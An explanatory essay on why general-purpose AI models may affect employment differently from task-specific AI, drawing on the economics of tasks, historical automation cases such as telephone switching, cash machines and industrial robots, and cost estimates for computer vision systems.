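# Why general-purpose AI may affect employment differently from task-specific AI

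## Task-specific AI, general-purpose models and the economics of tasks

Automation means using machines or software for work that people used to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) extended it to work that calls for perception or judgement, such as reading a scan or translating a letter. For a long time, engineers built, trained and paid for a separate AI system for each task or small family of related tasks. These systems are called task-specific AI. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text or computer code, are general-purpose, because the same trained model can summarise a contract and then debug a spreadsheet. Labour economists disagree about whether this difference affects employment. Their disagreement is hard to follow without the economics of tasks, an approach to automation that predates language models by many years.

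### One model per task, one model for many tasks

Many factories use cameras to catch defective products. According to *Vision-Language In-Context Learning Driven Few-Shot Visual Inspection Model* (Ueno, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), the developer of such a system usually collects a large number of images of a product and trains a model that works only for that product. What counts as a defect depends on the product. In one standard set of test images, for example, even the flawless pills have red spots. So when the factory starts making something else, someone has to collect new images and train again. *Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) puts the traditional requirement at thousands of images of good and defective items. Images of defective items are hard to collect in a well-run factory because it makes so few of them.

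People can use the same language model to translate a text or write a program by asking in ordinary words, without retraining it. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) point out in *GPTs are GPTs* that translation, classification and writing code used to require specialised models, which expert engineers built from data on the field in question. Language models can also write commands for other software, such as search engines, so they can act on information as well as produce it. An agent is a general-purpose model set up to carry out several steps in a row and use software tools on its own.

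A general-purpose model is one trained model that people can apply to many unrelated tasks with little or no retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term similarly but applies it more broadly, including image generators, robot controllers and even some predictors of molecular structure, since biologists can adapt those to a variety of problems. Language models matter most for employment because many jobs involve reading, writing and using a computer.

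Task-specific and general-purpose AI also differ in when the money is spent. The fixed cost of automating a task is the part that doesn't depend on how often the system runs. For the inspection model, it includes the images, labels and training, and the factory pays it again for each product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer pays that once for all tasks. Employers still have to spend something to fit the model to each job, and how much they have to spend matters a great deal.

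The boundary between task-specific and general-purpose AI is blurred, and inspection is a good example. Megahed and Chen tested two "decision models", Jev and Clef-Flash, which choose from a list of answers that the user supplies and attach a probability to each. The tests covered five inspection problems, among them metal pans, textiles and the staples on car pipes. With two reference images of sound items and two of defective ones, and no retraining, Jev classified between 75% and 100% of the test images correctly, depending on the problem, and Clef-Flash between 71% and 99%. These image counts understate the data used on four of the five problems, where the researchers used another 48 images of each kind to have a general-purpose agent improve the written descriptions of sound and defective items, and a further 17 to 25 to make the probabilities reliable. Even so, this takes far less work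 than collecting thousands of images and training a new model for each product. Jev and Clef-Flash can inspect many kinds of product, but they can't write an inspection report. Generality comes in degrees, so anyone making an argument about employment has to specify which kind of generality it relies on.

### How automating a task changes the demand for workers

A task is a unit of work, such as checking an invoice, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The distinction matters because machines rarely replace a whole occupation. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, reviews the standard economic model that builds on it. To produce a car, somebody has to design it, procure the parts, assemble them and weld them, and for each task the firm uses whichever is cheaper, people or machines. Write w for the hourly wage, a for the amount of the task that a worker completes in an hour, and c for the cost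 of having a machine complete one unit of it. Labour costs w/a per unit, so the firm automates the task when

c < w/a.

Until someone invents a suitable machine, c is effectively infinite. In this model, automation happens when c falls below w/a for some set of tasks.

Restrepo calls the machines "task-specific capital". A welding robot replaces people at welding car parts, order-handling software replaces them at receiving and dispatching sales orders, and each has its own c. A general-purpose model would be a single invention that lowers c for many tasks at once. The algebra allows this, but Restrepo's formulas for the effects on wages and employment are first-order approximations, valid when the newly automated set of tasks is small. That assumption seems safe for welding robots but is much less safe for a language model, which is reason enough to be careful about applying results from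 earlier waves of automation to the present one.

Automation both lowers and raises the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when automation lowers costs and output grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, also consider the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Economists call the resulting increase in labour demand reinstatement.

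The effects can offset one another, as in a hypothetical bookkeeping office that handles 1,000 client files a week. Each file takes ten hours, four for checking invoices and six for dealing with the client and settling doubtful items. That comes to 10,000 hours a week, or 250 people working 40 hours each. At $30 an hour, each file costs $300 in wages.

Now suppose software can check all the invoices in a file for $20. People spend six hours on each file instead of ten, so the same 1,000 files need 150 workers, and the displacement effect is 100 jobs. The cost of a file falls to $200, made up of $180 in wages and $20 for software. If the office passes the saving on to its clients and the lower price brings in 40% more work, 1,400 files need 210 workers, and the productivity effect restores 60 of the 100 jobs. If the office also starts selling advice based on spending patterns in the invoices,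 a service nobody offered before, and this employs 40 people, employment returns to 250.

This result depends on the new service, on how strongly demand responds to price, and on how much the software saves. Without the new service, a 33% price cut would have to bring in 67% more files for the office to get back to 250 workers, and demand in many markets does not respond that strongly. If the software cost $110 per file, the office would still buy it, since it replaces four hours of labour that cost $120. The office would still need 100 fewer people for the same work, but the price of a file would fall only to $290, which would attract hardly any new clients. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, meaning they are good enough to replace people but not good enough to make anything much cheaper. A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for employment than an excellent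 one, at least while both do the same tasks.

The example also leaves out effects on other businesses. If the 400 extra files came from rival offices, people there lost work, and the growth of the office that bought the software is weak evidence about employment overall. Restrepo makes the same point about studies of individual firms, which often find that firms expand after they automate. The example also omits gains elsewhere. Clients who pay less for bookkeeping have more to spend on other things, so part of the productivity effect appears in businesses unrelated to bookkeeping.

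Even if the office returns to 250 jobs, the same 250 people may not hold them. It may not want to hire someone who spent ten years checking invoices as an adviser. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) object that most basic versions of the task model assume displaced workers move to other work without friction, perhaps at lower pay, and that everyone finds a job. With that assumption, the model can explain whose wages rise and fall, but not how long people stay unemployed or whether finding work gets harder when many occupations shed workers at once.

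The software reduces wages from the whole cost of a file to 90% of it, however many clients turn up. Restrepo shows that automation generally lowers labour's share of income in the firms that adopt it, compared with firms that do not. This holds whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative price changes. The elasticity describes how firms respond to prices given what machines can already do, whereas automation expands what machines can do. Employment can therefore recover fully even as workers receive a smaller share of the income.

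The forces do not always balance across a whole economy, and whether they do is an empirical question. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the size of each effect from industry data to explain why employment had grown more slowly in the three decades before 2019 than in earlier decades. They found faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

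New tasks are the least predictable part of the account, and also where a technology's generality might help workers. Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Terminator Economy*, argue that new tasks appear only if a technology has effects beyond the narrow purpose it was designed for. If so, language models ought to create more new work than single-purpose machines do. The argument is plausible but too strong, because new work can also appear when automation leaves capable people available and employers elsewhere find uses for them. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found signs of this after automatic switching, a very narrow technology, replaced American telephone operators.

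### General-purpose technologies and general-purpose models

"General-purpose" has an older use in economics, and confusing it with the newer one causes a good deal of trouble. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a class of technologies with unusually large effects on growth, which they called general-purpose technologies. A technology belongs to the class if it meets three criteria:

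1. Most of the economy comes to use it.
2. It keeps improving.
3. It prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

The third criterion is especially important. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, describe a loop in which users invent applications, the applications encourage producers to improve the underlying technology, and the improvements make further applications possible. This loop means a general-purpose technology can raise productivity repeatedly, rather than once as an ordinary invention does. Electricity, for example, first powered street lighting and street railways, and only later powered redesigned factories and household appliances.

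Electricity was a general-purpose technology, but the machines that ran on it were built for specific tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) recounts that before electric motors, factories drove their machines by belts from a central steam plant. Electrification put a motor on each machine, so factories could arrange machines to suit the flow of materials, though it took decades to build factories that took advantage of this. People still had to design the washing machine and the vacuum cleaner separately, and progress on one did not produce the other.

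Machine learning, the family of methods by which computers learn from examples, may be a general-purpose technology. Goldfarb and colleagues compared 21 emerging technologies, including robotics, blockchain and 3D printing, using job advertisements from more than 40,000 online job boards. For each technology, they measured how evenly the advertisements mentioning it were spread across industries, the number and share that were for research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs were spread across industries. Machine learning and a group of related data technologies ranked at or near the top on all four measures. They conclude only that this group is "relatively likely" to be a general-purpose technology, because nobody knows how high a technology must score to qualify as one.

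Their data end in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. At that time a company that used machine learning usually had a model for each purpose, much as a factory had a motor on each machine. The method was general and the typical model was not. Eloundou and colleagues made the further claim that language models are a general-purpose technology in their own right. (Their title plays on the shared initials of general-purpose technologies and generative pre-trained transformers, the type of language model behind ChatGPT.)

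A general-purpose technology can spread through the whole economy as many separate devices that each do one thing. Conversely, a model that can do many things could still fail the three criteria for a general-purpose technology if few firms used it or nobody built anything on top of it. Most of what economists know about general-purpose technologies comes from cases like electricity, where each new use needed its own machine and often its own inventor. With a general-purpose model, some of the work of developing each use is already done when the model is released. How much is open to dispute, because a firm may still have to connect the model to its records, test it and reorganise work around it.

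### Reach and coverage

A technology's reach is the number of occupations it touches, and its coverage is the share of tasks within one occupation that it can do. Reach and coverage have very different consequences, but public discussion tends to conflate them, for example in headlines about the percentage of jobs that AI "affects".

Automatic telephone switching had a small reach but nearly complete coverage. It let callers with a dial connect their own local calls, which had been the local operators' job. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched over. But these jobs had made up only about 2% of employment among women aged 16 to 25, and automatic switching took over none of a typist's tasks.

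The cash machine also affected one occupation, but it did only part of the job. According to the Congressional Research Service, US bank tellers went from handing out cash to explaining financial services, and their number grew as banks opened more branches. Their number fell later, when banking moved online. Online banking increased coverage of the teller's job, while reach stayed much the same.

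The best-known early estimates of exposure to language models come from Eloundou and colleagues, who defined exposure as how far a technology could do, or speed up, the tasks of an occupation. In 2023 they estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half, counting software that developers would build around the models. Based on human raters' estimates, the models alone exposed at least half of the tasks of only 3% of workers. These estimates show that exposure was wide but uneven. They do not forecast job loss, because a task counts as exposed even if the model only helps a person do it faster. They also describe the models of early 2023, so they are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

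| Technology | Reach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone switching | One occupation | Nearly all of a local operator's work |
| Cash machine | One occupation | One large task; tellers kept the others |
| Welding robot | A few factory occupations | High for someone who only welds, low for someone who also assembles parts |
| Inspection model for one product | Inspectors on one production line | The visual check of that product |
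| Large language model | Most occupations | From almost nothing to more than half, depending on the job |

Where a technology belongs in the table depends on what counts as one technology. A single inspection model has a tiny reach, while computer vision as a whole has a large reach because it includes many such narrow models. The table distinguishes task-specific from general-purpose AI only if each row represents a single system.

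The tasks a system could do also differ from the tasks people use it for. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that workers in many sectors had adopted general-purpose AI, but usually for a narrow range of tasks.

Concentration of exposure is the degree to which a technology's effect on an occupation falls on a few tasks rather than all of them. It was high in the bookkeeping office, where the software did all of the invoice checking and none of the client work. Software that shortened every task by 40% would save the same four hours per file, but it wouldn't eliminate any task or change the character of anyone's job. Two occupations with the same average exposure can therefore have quite different prospects.

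### What a general-purpose model could change

A general-purpose model might shift labour demand more widely than task-specific AI because it can do tasks in more occupations. Even a small effect in each occupation would matter, since displaced workers usually look for jobs that resemble their old ones. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators found other work, including as typists and secretaries, and automating the switchboard had no effect on typing. A language model can affect both the old job and its nearest substitutes in the same year.

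General-purpose AI might also go deeper, automating more of the work within each job. If software could do nine of the ten hours of work in each of the bookkeeping office's files, 1,000 files would need only 25 people, and the office would have to find ten times as many files to keep all 250. When software did four of the ten hours, the office needed two thirds more files. Depth is harder to establish than width because it depends on the last few tasks in each job, which may be the ones software handles worst.

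Employers may also adopt AI faster than factory owners adopted electric motors. The Congressional Research Service observes that much of the work AI may change is already done on computers, so employers need not wait for new buildings as factory owners did. The effects may also fall on different people. Earlier automation mostly replaced the work of people with low or middling levels of education, who could generally avoid it by getting more schooling, but generative AI can do some of the tasks that people went to school to learn.

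Some economists expect AI to have modest effects on total employment, while others expect large falls in employment and wages if it comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces much of this disagreement to whether they assume general-purpose AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people can. In the notation of the task model, they disagree about how many tasks will ever satisfy c < w/a. If a large and growing set of tasks never does, displaced workers can move to those tasks, and the calculation in the bookkeeping office example can still hold. If almost every task does, new tasks will do little to help displaced workers, because general-purpose AI can do those as well.

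## What automation of single tasks has done to employment

Earlier waves of automation provide a baseline for judging general-purpose AI. When a machine took over one task or a small family of tasks, some occupations nearly vanished and others grew, while most people in other occupations kept working as before. The last result matters most for the comparison with language models, but it is also the hardest to establish, because economists can count lost jobs more easily than they can trace the effects of those losses on everyone else.

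### Telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and was the country's largest employer. Its operators, most of them young white women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, exchanges serving more than half of the network changed to mechanical switching, one city at a time.

This staggered timing makes it possible to compare cities that had automated with similar cities that had not. Lawrence and Lowell, two similar manufacturing towns ten miles apart in Massachusetts, automated in December 1924 and March 1939 respectively. For the years in between, Lowell gives a rough idea of how Lawrence would have fared if it had kept its operators. Feigenbaum and Gross used census records from 1910 to 1940 to make this kind of comparison across about 2,850 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had automated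 by 1940. AT&T does not seem to have automated mainly where other jobs were plentiful, which would have made the comparison misleading. The best predictor of early automation was the size of the city, since connecting calls by hand became unwieldy as the number of possible connections grew, and the results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for expected job growth in each city.

Women already working as operators when their city switched were often worse off ten years later. Many had changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that switched and cities that didn't. After ten years, operators in the cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job, a drop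 of about a third in the number who would otherwise have stayed. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points.

A 1933 government report describes what happened to 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and about a third had done neither. Many had been unemployed for a time and ended up earning less.

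Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch fared much better. Operating a switchboard had been a common first job, and turnover was so high that losing 2% of young women's jobs may have closed off an entry-level job to 10% to 15% of the largest cohorts. Yet the share of young women in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The estimated change in employment has a standard error of 0.43 points, so a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely, but the data do not rule it out at the usual significance threshold.

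Some of these women became typists, stenographers or secretaries, and the share of young women's jobs in those occupations rose by about half a percentage point. Others went into restaurant work, whose share rose by 0.8 points. Women aged 21 to 25 went into office and restaurant work in similar numbers, while those aged 16 to 20 went mostly into restaurant work, which paid less.

New work is a better explanation than the productivity effect for why employment held up. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that lawyers and doctors may have wanted stenographers for years but couldn't compete with the telephone company for staff. The productivity effect can't be the explanation, because AT&T usually cited the switch to dialling when it asked regulators to approve higher telephone rates, and dialling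 saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone.

If so, the recovery depended on how keen other employers were to hire. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe at first, overall employment of young women did fall after the switch. The effects were also worse in manufacturing cities, where the main industries mostly hired men. Wage data are too sparse to show whether pay fell, since they are consistent with a change of 10% in either direction.

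### Bank tellers and radiologists

The number of American bank tellers grew as cash machines spread in the 1970s and 1980s. To see why, suppose a bank has 100 branches with 20 tellers each, and cash machines allow it to run each branch with 14. The existing branches then need 600 fewer tellers. But each branch is now cheaper to run, so the bank may open more of them, and with 143 branches it would employ about as many tellers as before.

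Tellers are weaker evidence that automation creates jobs than people often assume. The Congressional Research Service describes the link only as an association. American states were also relaxing their limits on branch banking in those decades, so banks would probably have opened some of the new branches anyway. Nobody ran a comparison for tellers like the one Feigenbaum and Gross could make between Lawrence and Lowell.

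The same reasoning fits the later decline in teller jobs. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch, but demand for branches had kept tellers in work. Online banking weakened that demand because customers who bank online have less need for a branch. An occupation can survive the automation of one task and then shrink when another technology arrives, so its survival is a poor guide to how later technologies will affect it.

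Employment of radiologists has so far grown, as in the more hopeful part of the tellers' story. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers* reports that he expected deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, to do the job better than radiologists within five to ten years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10% over the decade and that the country had a "huge shortage" of them. According to CNN, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects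 employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

These figures refute the prediction, but they don't show that AI created work for radiologists. The American population has aged, and older people need more scans. Ageing could have increased hiring enough to produce the 10% growth, which is only about 1% a year, even if AI reduced hiring. High pay and a shortage show that demand exceeded supply, but not what demand would have been without the software.

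Hinton has since narrowed his claim substantially, clarifying that he was speaking only about image analysis. Even that task has proved hard to automate completely. In Knowable Magazine, Stanford University radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out that AI which reads some images more reliably than a skilled radiologist will still make mistakes that a person would not. A radiologist therefore has to evaluate its decisions. This protects employment as long as checking takes a good part of the time that reading used to take, or hospitals order enough additional scans to make up the difference.

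### Translators

Machine translation is the closest of these cases to a language model, since it works with text and costs its users little or nothing. Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) reports that translator employment declined in the parts of the United States where more people adopted Google Translate. The underlying study compared 695 local labour markets.

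Places where people use a translation app heavily may differ in other ways, such as how many languages their residents speak. The study therefore also uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much people use the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. This approach supported the original result. Its reliability depends on whether the chosen variable really affects translators' jobs only through app use, which is always partly a matter of judgement.

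Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight increase in the use of Google Translate was associated with a 0.71% drop in the growth of translator jobs, and that the total came to about 28,000 fewer positions. Because the estimate concerns growth, the total is better read as jobs that were never created than as dismissals.

Automation affected translators more gradually than telephone operators, whose work disappeared on the day a city switched to automatic exchanges. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of interpreters and translators almost stopped growing around 2010, and their pay began to fall relative to the economy-wide average at about the same time. Early machine translation was plainly worse than a professional's work, but many customers don't need professional quality. A rough version may be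 enough for a restaurant menu or an email from a supplier. A mediocre tool can therefore take over the easier work in a market without replacing anyone outright, and much of the harm falls on people who would otherwise have entered the occupation.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills across occupations and industries, not just among translators. An employer who hires a Spanish-speaking hotel receptionist or sales manager, for example, may be paying partly for translation, the one task Google Translate did. Task-specific AI can therefore affect many jobs if its task is common enough, although it will do only a small part of most of them.

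### AI at work before language models

During the 2010s, companies used machine learning for many separate tasks, such as predicting demand or detecting fraud. A large combined effect on employment should have been visible in hiring data.

Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied AI's effect on employment using American online job advertisements from 2010 onwards. Because they could not directly observe which workplaces used AI, they measured how closely the tasks in each establishment's jobs matched what AI could do at the time, reasoning that those with a closer match had more to gain from adopting it. Those establishments did later advertise more jobs requiring AI skills. They also reduced their hiring for other jobs and changed the skills they asked for in the positions that remained.

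Across whole occupations and industries, however, the researchers detected no relationship between exposure to AI and growth in employment or wages. They favour the most natural interpretation, which is that AI was replacing some labour where employers used it, but too few used it for the effect to appear in the totals. Workers whom one establishment did not hire may also have found the same kind of job at another. The result therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect, and job advertisements don't record what happened to people already in work.

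Other research has found better outcomes for workers. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of firms' AI use from 2010 to 2023, in which firms that adopted AI grew enough to employ more people even in the jobs where AI could do more of the tasks, though some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that the AI tools of the 2010s raised fears of large job losses but had not had widespread effects on employment across the economy.

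The effect of narrow AI on employment is the fairest baseline for judging language models, because it concerns AI rather than switchboards or cash machines. But it is a weak baseline, because narrow AI was still spreading when language models arrived. Nobody will now find out what it would have done to employment by itself.

### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are less specialised than earlier factory machines. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging. Looms and cranes do not qualify. But robots still do only a small range of physical tasks, and someone has to set each one up for its job, so they count as task-specific technology.

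Statistics on robots usually cover countries and industries, not towns. Economists therefore estimate how many robots each area probably gained from the industries it had at the start:

exposure of an area = the sum, over all industries, of (share of the area's workers in the industry) × (robots added per thousand workers in that industry).

If one in ten of a town's workers makes cars, and carmakers nationwide add 100 robots per thousand workers while other industries add none, the town's exposure to robots is ten per thousand workers. Researchers can check whether employment grew more slowly in towns with higher exposure, after allowing for other differences such as competition from imports.

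Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, which are areas within which most people both live and work, by their exposure to robots. They measured progress in robotics by the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States, so that problems specific to American industries would not distort the results. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and its average wage by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure. The areas that later gained the most robots had shown no unusual trend between 1970 and 1990, before robotics advanced rapidly, which makes it less likely that they were already declining.

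The national effect is smaller than the local one because people elsewhere in the country pay less for goods that robots help to make, and some of them receive a share of the extra profits. Allowing for these benefits, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. These national estimates need more assumptions than the local ones because comparing areas cannot measure benefits that all areas share. The number of American robots rose by roughly one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the same figures approximate the total national effect over that period, though the effect was considerably larger in places with many factories.

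German manufacturers adopted robots much more intensively, with quite different results. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used almost the same method to study 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs but about 2 more jobs outside manufacturing, leaving total employment roughly unchanged.

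| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | Fell, most sharply in the industries with the most exposure | 1.7 fewer per robot |
| Jobs in other local industries | Fell in construction, retail and personal services | About 2 more per robot, mostly in services to businesses |
| Total local employment | About 6 fewer jobs per robot | No detectable change |

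The estimate that new jobs elsewhere in the German economy offset those lost in manufacturing is uncertain. Dauth and colleagues calculate standard errors in two ways. With the more cautious method, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant in their preferred estimates. Most of the new jobs were in business services, which include computing, cleaning and security. German firms were outsourcing more of this work during the period, and a cleaner who moves from a carmaker's payroll to a contractor's counts as one job lost in manufacturing and one gained in services. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that automation may have contributed to the outsourcing. To the extent that it did, the figures overstate both the jobs lost to automation and the jobs gained elsewhere.

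The burden also fell on different people than in the American telephone exchanges, where existing workers suffered and newcomers adapted. German factory workers in regions with more robots became more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a new and better-paid role, although those who had to leave their plant lost earnings. Most of the lost manufacturing jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have entered. Those young people started out in services instead, and more of them went to university.

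Institutions may account for much of the difference. Dismissing staff is expensive in Germany, which gives a firm a reason to retrain a welder whose task a robot now does. The job losses were also concentrated in regions with weaker unions. Another possible explanation is that Germany exports a lot of cars, so a carmaker that cut its costs could sell more abroad. Robots in car production accounted for the growth in service jobs. Two countries are too few to separate these explanations. But similar machines can evidently affect employment differently, so a forecast based only on what a technology can do leaves out a lot.

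### How far the losses spread

Narrow automation can nearly eliminate an occupation, as it did with local telephone operators, or leave it larger than before, as with bank tellers for a time. The direct losses were limited to certain jobs. Welding robots, for example, could not do a factory's bookkeeping. Displaced workers might have to accept lower pay or move to another town, but the machine that replaced them could not do most other jobs.

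A machine's limits restrict which tasks it can take over, but the loss of income it causes can spread much further, especially in a place with one dominant industry. When robots replaced factory workers in American areas that depended on manufacturing, employment also fell among shop assistants and builders, although no robot took over their work. Factory workers who lost their jobs or took pay cuts had less to spend, so local businesses suffered too. The estimate of six jobs lost per robot includes these indirect losses.

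Studying technologies one at a time may also make narrow automation seem less disruptive than it was. A factory worker in the 1990s could lose a job to a robot and find that software had taken over the clerical work they might have moved into. Each technology had its own limits, but workers faced several technologies at once. Feigenbaum and Gross note that telephone switching directly affected a small share of total employment compared with broad categories such as software, robots or AI. Cases that are well suited to research, with one machine, one job and a clear date, are less like a period in which many tasks are changing at once.

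The damage was also limited because AT&T took nearly 60 years to finish automating its exchanges. The change was abrupt within each city, but cities switched at different times, so operators across the country did not all need new work at once. Feigenbaum and Gross reason that mechanical switching was profitable only in telephone markets above a certain size, and that this threshold fell as the equipment improved. Smaller cities therefore generally switched later, long after engineers had shown that a machine could do the work.

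## The cost of automating one more task

Like mechanical telephone switching, AI pays for itself only above a certain scale. A firm that does little of a task may never recover the cost of building a system for it, so it leaves the work to people even if software could do it. General-purpose models could lower this threshold by making it cheap to add one more task. Whether they do depends on which costs firms can share and which each firm has to pay again for every task.

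### What a vision system costs

The most detailed estimates are for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, identified 414 tasks in American businesses that computer vision could do, such as checking products at the end of an assembly line. They asked people familiar with these tasks how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of a system that does equally well. The cost has four parts:

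- Engineering: a team builds and installs the system for $1,765,000, then maintains it for $242,840 a year.
- Data: someone collects and labels images, and the number needed rises steeply with the accuracy required.
- Training: engineers adapt an existing vision model to these images, and repeat the work every year because products and conditions change.
- Running: computing power costs about 40 cents for each hour of human work replaced.

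Write E, D and T for the initial cost of engineering, data and training, M for yearly maintenance, R for yearly running costs, and D′ and T′ for the data and computing used in each year's retraining. Over a life of five years, the system costs

E + D + T + the sum, for t = 0 to 4, of [(M + D′)/1.05^t + (R + T′)/(1.05 × 1.22)^t].

The 1.05 discounts future spending by 5% a year, and the 1.22 allows for computing power getting cheaper. A firm gains by automating if this total is less than it would pay people for the same task over the same five years. Most of the system's cost stays the same however much work it does, while the cost of labour grows with the work. Automation therefore has a minimum viable scale, the amount of work at which the system and the labour cost the same.

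A small bakery would save too little from automating one task to cover the cost of building the system. Suppose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year, or roughly $65,000 over five years after discounting. Engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million. The bakery would need some 220 bakers to recover that, and more to cover the cost of images.

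Running the system, by contrast, would cost only about $240 a year, or 40 cents an hour compared with $24 for a baker. The system easily passes the standard task model's test, c < w/a, but it would still be a very bad investment because the test leaves out the fixed cost, which for small firms is almost all of the cost.

Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate only 23% of vision work, measured by pay. About 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. These results reflect costs around 2023, so they explain why narrow AI spread slowly better than they show what firms can afford now.

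The engineering figures are the weakest part of the calculation. Svanberg and colleagues took them from a single case study of a forecasting project that did not involve images, and applied them to every task. But the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on them. Cutting engineering costs by four fifths raised the share worth automating to no more than 33%. If data and computing power were free, and a small team built the system for $165,000 and maintained it for $122,840 a year, the share would reach 49%, but the bakery would still need about 55 bakers to break even.

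The work that computer vision could do is spread across so many small firms and small tasks that moderately cheaper systems would make little more of it worth automating. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. For some tasks, even a $1,000 system would cost more than it saved.

### Automating part of a task

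Firms can also buy a less accurate system and keep people for the cases it can't settle. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, added this option to the calculation. Suppose people would cost L to do the whole task, and δ is the part of it that depends on looking at things. If a system saves a fraction r of that visual work and costs κ, the firm pays

[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × L + κ.

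A more accurate system raises both r and κ, and the firm chooses the accuracy that minimizes the total. In radiology, for example, a hospital might use software to separate normal scans from abnormal ones and leave the diagnosis to a radiologist.

Li and colleagues trained vision models under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size to find out how fast κ rises. When a task had only two possible answers, such as "defective" and "sound", a small system saved 80% of the visual labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size saved 91%. With 500 possible answers, the same expansion raised the saving from 35% to 75%. On easy tasks, a small system therefore achieves most of the saving, and the rest requires much more data and computing.

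Li and colleagues found that if each firm built its own systems, automation would save about 11% of the pay for visual work, with 2.4 percentage points coming from full automation and 8.4 from partial automation. Unlike the earlier figure of 23%, this one leaves out the non-visual part of each task and counts only the labour a system actually saves. It also relies on a survey from late 2023 and on many of Svanberg and colleagues' cost figures, so it describes much the same period. The drop therefore does not mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

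Automation saves much more when firms share a system. It saves 96.7% of the pay for visual work if one system serves all the firms in an industry group, and 99.6% if one serves the whole economy. Svanberg and colleagues had found a similar jump, from 23% to 88%. Sharing also changes which kind of automation is profitable. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8% of the pay, because the cost of reaching high accuracy is small compared with the wages of millions of workers.

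Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be cheapest in the long run. Their numbers support this only as long as firms build separate systems or share them in small groups. In computer vision, at least, people keep part of the task mainly because nobody has spread the cost of the last few percentage points of accuracy across enough firms.

Economy-wide sharing is an upper bound that real firms will not reach. Svanberg and colleagues point out that software for spotting broken bones in X-rays may not recognise cancer in an ultrasound, although the occupational database groups the two tasks together. Firms may also refuse to give an outside supplier their images, and the supplier has to persuade each firm to buy. Even complete sharing would save less than 4% of all American pay, because vision is a small part of most jobs.

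### Sharing across users and across tasks

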